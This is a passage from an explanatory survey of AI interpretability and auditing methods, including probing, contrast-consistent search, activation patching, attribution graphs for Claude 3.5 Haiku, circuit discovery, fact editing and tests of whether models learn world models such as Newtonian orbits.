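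*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure. Grisi and colleagues point out that the index used by Kömen and colleagues leaves out many images. On one collection of breast cancer images, it used fewer than half for every model. They instead check, for each image, whether images of the same tissue type from other hospitals are closer than images of a different type from the same hospital. In all 20 models they tested, some images were closer to those of a different type from the same hospital. The share ranged from 9.2 per cent for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3 per cent for Hibou-L. Models that did better on this measure also lost less accuracy when classifiers could use the hospital as a shortcut.

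Despite these weaknesses, the twelve pathology foundation models tested in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) were consistently more robust than older, conventional image networks under eleven realistic kinds of image change.

The pathology studies also depend on records of which hospital each image came from, so they can test only for a shortcut that someone already suspects. A representation may contain information that a classifier never uses. Sourget and colleagues could predict patients' age and sex from the representations of all six chest X-ray models, but they caution that this does not show the models use either to diagnose disease.

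### Objections to feature attribution

Different attribution methods often give different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods and found a median rank correlation between them below 0.5. It argues that this disagreement is unsurprising because many of these methods measure different things.

Methods often differ in their baseline, the input with which they compare the actual one. In the tiny network, the first X-ray scored 7. If the baseline is a blank image, which scores 0, the text contributes 5 and the lungs contribute 2. If the baseline is an image with clear lungs and the same amount of text, which scores 5, the text contributes nothing and the lungs contribute 2. Both answers are correct, so an auditor should check that two methods use the same baseline before treating a disagreement between them as a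 warning.

Tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three existing tests and shows that they can rank the same two explanations differently. An explanation that does well on such a test may still not help people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which attribution methods helped users understand a model in two of three tasks. Faithfulness scores poorly predicted which methods helped, and some of the least useful methods scored among the highest.

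*Sparks of Explainability* also notes that a highlighted region shows which part of an image a model responds to, but not what it responds to in that part. If a method highlights a label on an X-ray, the model might be responding to the words, their brightness or their position. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a method that names the concepts a model uses. When a model had to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, "wiring" was among the top concepts. It matched images with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, equipment that shows a doctor already suspected illness.

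Changing the input tests an explanation more directly. Adding a logo to the truck pictures confirmed what BiLRP had suggested about CLIP. Removing the part of an input that should matter can be just as informative. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study in which hiding the lungs in chest X-rays did not affect how well some models detected COVID-19, and another in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100 per cent accuracy from only the silent parts of recorded speech.

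## Following an answer through the model's internal computation

Knowing which words or pixels affect a model's answer does not explain how the model computes that answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers per token into another. The last layer's output gives the probabilities for the next token. Researchers examine the numbers passed between layers, called activations, to find out what information the model has computed and which of it affects the answer.

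### What a probe can show

If a probe can accurately predict from a model's representation of an image whether the image shows something red, the representation contains information about that colour, as Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) explain in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*.

This is a weak finding on its own, because the raw pixels already contain everything a network could compute from them. A powerful enough probe could compute the colour even if the network had not. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, so that success means the network has made the information easy to read.

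A simple probe can also miss information that a representation contains. Suppose a representation places red squares at (0, 0), blue squares at (1, 0), blue circles at (0, 1) and red circles at (1, 1). No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour fails, although the four kinds of object form separate clusters. Laina and colleagues instead predict in the opposite direction, from an image's labels to its cluster, which lets them detect "red square" as a concept. Both methods require someone to have labelled the concept first.

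Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked the true answer first for some questions that their models never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information present in networks, but researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

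### Looking for truth without an answer key

A probe for truth needs examples that people have marked true or false, so it may learn to predict what people believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search, which uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

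For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one version ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, to remove the effect of the words themselves. A linear probe then gave each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimised

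(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Contrast-consistent search answered an average of 71.2 per cent of questions correctly across five models and ten datasets. The models' own outputs were right 67.2 per cent of the time after an adjustment to balance the two answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while contrast-consistent search on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The method sorts questions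 into two groups without determining which group is "Yes". For these results, the researchers used labels to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise the loss without tracking truth. For example, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it sets *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. This probe would answer "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" (14 letters) and "Are cats birds?" (12 letters). The same construction works for any yes-no property of a question. As with the hidden factors of an image, several solutions fit equally well, and inductive bias determines which one training finds.

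The theorem shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe might not be able to express them, and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, after adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Many of the probes instead detected the added word with 100 per cent accuracy, and whether a probe did so depended on its random starting values.

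In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and stated an opinion that the researchers had randomly assigned to her. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another test, the prompt only described Alice's general views, and almost half of the probes predicted her opinion when the text was about a company. A standard method that finds the direction of greatest variation in the activations made similar predictions to contrast-consistent search. The consistency loss therefore seems to contribute little, and contrast-consistent search probably worked originally because truth was the most prominent difference in clean datasets.

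*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts this criticism and proposes normalising the activations within clusters of similar examples, which could remove a distraction such as "Banana" if it produces a cluster of its own. Truth is then more likely to be the most prominent feature left, but any other remaining feature can still satisfy the loss. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have trouble separating what a model knows from what a character it is imitating would say.

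### Changing an activation to test its use

Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation by changing it and measuring the effect on the output. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version called causal tracing. It runs the model three times, for example on "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. The model processes the normal prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save all the activations.
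2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but replace the activation at one token and layer with the saved one from the normal run.

The tracing effect is

(probability with noise and the restored activation) − (probability with noise).

If the third run raised the probability to 0.462, restoring the activation would have recovered half the probability that the noise removed. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, such as five or ten, so the result indicates only an approximate location.

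Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the answer. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into a normal run to test whether the original was necessary. The two tests can disagree. If two parts of the network both carry the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle, restoring either one may be enough, but corrupting only one may have no effect. The results also depend on the kind of corruption, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Researchers may replace an activation with zero, its average value, or its value on a different prompt, and each choice may lead them to different components.

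### Splitting activations into readable features

Patching can locate important activations without revealing what they represent. A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token using many small units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

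A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Training rewards it for rebuilding the original activations from as few active features as possible. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. It minimises

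(squared error in predicting the MLP outputs) + λ × (penalty on active features),

where λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active for each token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

People name a feature by reading passages that activate it and checking which words it makes more likely. A feature active on many mentions of Texas might get the label "Texas". These labels are approximate. One of the features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under the basketball player Michael Jordan responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists known problems of sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that change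 with the random seed used in training.

### From Dallas to Austin in an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features and hold the attention patterns fixed. The contribution of one feature to another is then

(activation of the first feature) × (weight of the connection between them).

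If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 1.5, it adds 3 to the second feature's input. The second feature's total input is the sum of the contributions from all earlier features, the model's input and any correction terms. A program works backwards from the answer and removes the least important features and connections. People group related features by hand.

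*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a prompt asking for the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", which it could have done by memorising a similar sentence or by working out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that favour "Austin". The graph also contains a path that skips the Texas step, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

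The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. They inhibited each group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

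The researchers also built a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a probe for Texas would give, because changing the intermediate step changed the answer in the predicted way. Features for some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, which suggests that these replacements fit less naturally into the computation.

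Other answers came from several routes at once. Ameisen and colleagues asked a smaller model, with 18 layers, to complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One route went from Michael Jordan to basketball, and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one route computed the last digit and others estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that this explanation predicts.

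### What the graph leaves unexplained

Transcoder features do not fully reproduce the original activations, so the graph includes error nodes that make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes or trace them further back. For a representative graph of the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80, which includes partial credit for explaining a feature's inputs. A stricter score, based on complete paths from the prompt to the answer, was 0.61. Without the error nodes and fixed attention patterns, the substitute for this model matched the original's next token about half the time.

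Another limitation is that the attention patterns are fixed, so the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to break down the attention computation as well.

The substitute may also reach the same answer by a different method. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and the substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew much larger over further layers. Direct tests on the original model are therefore essential, especially for long chains of features.

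Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They warn that failing to find dangerous reasoning with this method would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because the method could easily have missed it. The Dallas graph also concerns only one prompt, so an auditor would need further tests to know whether the model finds other capitals in the same way.

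### Many explanations of one small network

An explanation that passes its tests may still have rivals that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this with networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs *A* and *B* is 1. Two of the ways to compute this are:

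- (*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)
- (*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

Both give the right output every time, but through different intermediate steps. The researchers first looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly without the rest, and found 85. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations such as "and" and "or". On average, 535.8 interpretations per circuit were consistent with the neurons' activations, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

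They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so intervening on the network, as patching does, did not establish which algorithm it was using.

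As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this comparison had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour well enough. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to change a particular answer, but an auditor often wants to predict behaviour on untested inputs, and two explanations that agree on the tested inputs might disagree on those. The researchers also acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models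 should explain why.

### Different circuits and different mechanisms

Two studies from 2026 examined what different circuits mean in language models. In one, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on continuing a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in the models' training data. For each condition, a program searched for a circuit by repeatedly removing the connections that affected the output least, producing 75 circuits in total.

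The models seem to handle common and rare tokens by the same method, although the circuits found for them looked different and those for rare tokens were larger. Connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Activations from runs with common and rare tokens were interchangeable. Repeated searches with the same group of tokens also found different circuits, so the search seems to pick one of many equivalent sets of connections.

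To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests found separate mechanisms in these models. The researchers also found that a common way of testing circuits inflated measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it keeps every outgoing connection from a selected component instead of only the selected connections. Their study does not rule out differences at particular token positions or among the features inside a component.

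Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that a single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

(circuit's score − score with everything disabled) / (full model's score − score with everything disabled),

where the score is how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. If these scores are 4.2 for the circuit, 5 for the full model and 1 with everything disabled, faithfulness is 3.2/4 = 0.8.

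In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found using addition problems had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on remembering which object was in which box. A circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit could have mistaken it for one mechanism that handles both tasks.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, in three models. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked well on the other's examples. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In the box task, one model's circuit for recalling the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own examples and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the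 other.

The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the tokens were, while Rai and colleagues changed the form or complexity of the problem. Their results also agree on the task of continuing repeated sequences, where all nine pairs of circuits in the second study transferred both ways. In both studies, testing each circuit in a pair on the other circuit's examples was more informative than comparing the circuits' connections.

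### Why locating a fact need not show where to edit it

If a model gives a wrong or outdated answer, a developer might try to find the weights that store the fact and change them. The editing method ROME changes the weights of one MLP layer so that, for example, the model completes "Paris is located in" with a different country. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on average results from causal tracing.

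Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each fact, and used ROME to replace it with a false one by editing various layers. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, an increase from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

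At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing found more information about the fact. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. This may be partly because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But the researchers found the same lack of connection when they used other editing methods, models and datasets.

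Tracing tests whether restoring an activation is enough to bring back the right answer, while an edit only has to override that answer at some point in the computation. Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing then helped predict the edit's success, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

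A successful edit shows that a developer can change an answer, but it does not show where the model stored the original fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives an example in which edits at a chosen location seem to provide strong evidence that a behaviour is located there, although it is not. An auditor should also check that the change carries over to paraphrases, such as "Paris is situated in", and leaves related facts, such as the location of Marseille, unchanged.

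### Tracing a circuit back to its training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) connect a model's internal components to the training examples that helped form them. They mainly study induction heads, which are parts of an attention layer that continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", an induction head makes "B" more likely.

Their method adapts influence functions by replacing the loss on a query with a measure *f* of how well the head does its job. A training example *z* gets the score

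−∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where EK-FAC again approximates the Hessian and the calculation covers only the head's own weights. If a higher *f* means a stronger head, a positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would strengthen it.

For four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, the researchers scored all the training data from the period when the models' induction heads were forming. They then repeated that part of the training with up to 10 per cent of the examples removed or duplicated. Removing the highest-scoring examples delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating them made the heads form sooner. The same changes to random examples had little effect.

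Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX documents and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Examples that strongly influenced one induction head also influenced others, but had much less influence on heads with different functions. The scores therefore seem to identify data that help the model learn the general mechanism, which several heads carry out.

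An induction head, like a model's knowledge of the moon's diameter, has no single source. The influential examples mostly affected how soon the heads formed. The heads eventually reached a similar strength with or without them, and kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the examples during part of the training.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether repetition itself was responsible. They used a language model to describe the patterns in the 2,000 top examples for the smallest Pythia model and to write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised the four models' induction scores by 10 to 16 per cent. The largest model's score rose by 9.8 per cent with text based on the smallest model's patterns, compared with 2.6 per cent with text based on patterns from its own top examples.

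The models' ability to use earlier parts of a long text to predict later ones became stronger or weaker along with the induction heads. This supports the theory that the heads help to produce that ability, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the data may have affected both separately. They also scored training data for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain these models to check the results. The method leaves out any effect an example has on the head through earlier components of the network.

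Researchers must also know which component to study before they can trace its data. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) proposes tracing examples to a readable description of the model's behaviour instead, so an auditor could use the method without first finding a circuit.

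## Testing whether a model has learned the rule behind its data

Following the computation behind one answer leaves open whether a model would apply the same rule to a new problem, and so does accurate prediction. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict a planet's position without knowing why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation,

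*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. For one planet circling one star, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same path. But Newton's law also gives the force on the planet, and the path it would take if a second star passed by.

A model has learned a world model if it has captured the states and rules that generate its data, such as the masses and velocities of planets and the law of gravitation. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this called the inductive bias probe.

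### How the inductive bias probe works

The probe examines how a trained model generalises when it learns new tasks from a few examples. If the model has learned the rule, it should treat two inputs alike whenever they lead to the same state under that rule. In its simplest form, the test has four steps:

1. Choose the rule to test, and use it to work out the state behind each input. In a board game, the input might be the list of moves so far and the state the resulting board.
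2. Invent a task by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1, so that inputs in the same state share a label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled inputs, then record its answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with new random labels, 100 times in all, and compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

The comparison gives two scores:

R = share of same-state pairs that get the same answer

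D = 1 − (share of different-state pairs that get the same answer).

For example, suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can move right, move left or stay. The inputs "right" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "stay" and "right, left" both end at position 1. In each task, the tester teaches the model the labels of "right" and "right, left". One model tracks the walker's position. Another only counts the moves, so it gives "stay" the same answer as "right", and "right, stay" the same answer as "right, left". The table lists their answers for "right", "right, stay", "stay" and "right, left", in that order.

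| Label of position 1 | Label of position 2 | Model that tracks position | Model that counts moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Both models always get the two taught inputs right, so their training error is the same. Testing two same-state pairs on four tasks gives eight comparisons. The model that tracks position gives matching answers in all eight (R = 1), and the model that counts moves does so in four (R = 0.5), which is no better than chance.

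The four different-state pairs make 16 comparisons. The model that tracks position gives different answers in 8 of them (D = 0.5), and the model that counts moves does so in 4 (D = 0.25). Even a perfect model has D = 0.5 here, because two random labels match half the time. A model that always answered 0 would have R = 1 but D = 0, so the tester needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

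### A different law of gravity for each sample

Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. Its inputs were the positions of each system's star and planets at regular intervals, and it learned to predict the next positions. Its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because planets move little between observations. Predicting that a planet will stay where it is has an *R*² of about 0.998 one step ahead, measured against guessing each orbit's average position. The model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of the stay-put prediction one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

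The state of a solar system consists of numbers, so the invented tasks were to compute random weighted sums of the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force. The training data included two observations from each test system, and the masses in a system never change, so the model mainly had to work out how the force varied with distance. A symbolic regression program then searched for a short formula that matched the model's predictions.

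The researchers ran this search on five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas, none resembling Newton's law. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. Another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). They also gave the true states to a simple method that copies from the most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times, so the task was feasible.

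Vafa and colleagues call the samples "galaxies", but all five came from the same fine-tuned model and the same set of test systems. The model's predictions were probably too erratic for any short formula to fit well, so the program returned a different poor fit each time. This is more likely than the model containing five separate laws.

The researchers also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each one a planet's path and the force at 10 of the 450 points along it, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other points were poor, although these models had been trained on text about physics. A model that can state a law may therefore fail to apply it when the question doesn't mention that law.

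### Enough of the board to play Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them the board. Each network's preferred next move was legal at least 99 per cent of the time. But the transformer, the design behind most language models, scored only 0.70 for treating move lists alike when they led to the same board, and 0.62 for telling them apart when they led to different boards.

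The researchers then fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. The probe gave similar evidence. The transformer scored 0.63 at telling apart boards that allowed different legal moves, and 0.46 when the boards allowed the same ones. It had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, which was all its training rewarded.

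These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because a transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, as well as or better than the trained one. But when both learned to judge which player had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. Training had clearly taught the first transformer something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between a combined probe score and performance on three tasks of this kind, but that score cannot explain the difference in accuracy between these two transformers.

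Earlier studies of Othello models also conflict. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites one arguing that the board positions found by probes affect the model's moves, and another finding that the model's internal representation of the game is fragmented.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed because of three design choices. They changed each one in a simpler setting, with one planet orbiting a fixed star.

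The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated representations, so the model had to learn from the data that they were close together. It never fully did so. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the representations with a linear formula, the *R*² was only 0.86. In a simpler test with waves, they found that the shortfall followed

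1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the data only cuts it by a factor of about 2.2.

They therefore gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up as the model predicted from its own predictions, and the simulated planet could fall into the star or fly away. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the positions during training taught the model to cope with such errors.

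The last change was to the context length, the number of past positions that the model could use. Newton's laws require only two. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the star and Δ*t* is the time between observations, then approximately

**r**(next) = 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) + **a**Δ*t*².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path towards the star, and the acceleration **a** has size *GM*/*r*², where *M* is the star's mass. In the simulations, *GM* was 1 and Δ*t* was 0.2, so the size of that term is 0.04 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 2. A model given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to this force to predict the next one, whereas a model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

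Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions and direction of the ellipse. The table gives the *R*² of the probes.

| Past positions available | Forces | Ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

The ellipse model predicted better because it used many observations, which made it less sensitive to an error in any one of them. A developer who chose between the models by accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore pick the one that represents forces less precisely. That model would be the right choice for predicting more orbits of the same kind, but it could be the wrong one for estimating forces or predicting paths that are no longer ellipses because a second star has arrived. Liu and colleagues expect the force model to work better in such unfamiliar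 situations but did not test this.

Their result also does not show that a context of two positions would have fixed the original model. Their simulations kept the star's mass constant, but it varied in the data of Vafa and colleagues, so the model had to infer it from the motion. Two positions give the planet's location and velocity, but at least three are needed to measure how sharply the path bends, which depends on the star's mass.

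### Disagreement over the tests

Fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge that a tester is looking for. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and tested the model on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits. When they applied a linear probe to the unchanged network, its force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. The same probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network had made the forces easier to read. After full fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, and the network lost some of its information about speed and distance as it adapted to that data.

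Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original network predicted poorly, and a linear probe could recover almost no information about energy from it. After fine-tuning, its energy estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to estimate energy during the fine-tuning used to test it.

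Vafa and colleagues could reply that their probe is meant to measure how a model adapts to new tasks. If fine-tuning on a small dataset destroys a model's information about forces, a developer who adapts the model this way will get bad force estimates, whatever the original network contained. The linear probe instead measures what information was available before fine-tuning.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found that a network may not use a physical quantity even when a linear probe can easily read it from the network's internal features. They trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy from it almost perfectly, but replacing this value with the energy of a different swing left the next prediction essentially unchanged. When they used the same features to predict how high the pendulum would swing, replacing the energy value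 did change the answer. They found the same pattern for energy in a simulated orbit. In one comparison, every model's internal features contained the relevant quantity, but how much a model used that quantity predicted the model's accuracy under new conditions, with a correlation of 0.97.

The high *R*² for forces that Liu et al. and Internò et al. report is therefore incomplete evidence of a Newtonian model. However, Liao and Cao studied quantities such as energy, which stay constant and which a network does not need to predict the next step. A network that sees only two positions does need something equivalent to the force. Overwriting the force in such a network would directly test whether the network uses it.

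A larger experiment from November 2026 also found that different measures of physical knowledge disagree. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several models of about 109 million weights on orbits, then fine-tuned them on 25 force measurements per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect. A plain next-token model scored 0.337 and the best variant scored 0.544, but each score comes from a single training run.

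The variant that best predicted ordinary orbits had built-in information about the distances and relative motion between bodies, but a different variant did best on forces. The orbit model's average squared error in position was 0.063, compared with 0.203 for a similar model without this information. But angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifted about a third more in its orbits.

### The tester has to know the rule

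Someone has to specify the rule or quantity in advance for all these tests. Vafa and colleagues had to know which boards were the same, and Liu and colleagues had to know to look for forces and ellipses. Both groups acknowledge this limitation. Physics and board games make good test cases because people already know the rules, but auditors would often like to check models of illness, markets or human behaviour, where nobody knows all the rules.

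A low score also does not show what the model learned instead. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues had thought of one alternative, that the networks grouped boards by their legal moves, so they could test it. Even a high score can fit more than one rule, just as many explanations of one small network can pass the same tests.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) proposes a test based on behaviour. A system first explores an environment with no set goal, then answers questions about how it works, such as whether one state can be reached from another or whether the rules have changed. The tester doesn't need to find a particular quantity inside the network, but still has to know the right answers and choose questions that would expose a false rule.

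### Tests of video and robot models

Developers of video and robot systems often use the term "world model" for any model that predicts what will happen next, whether or not it has learned the underlying rules. Several tests from 2026 compare these models' output with known physics.

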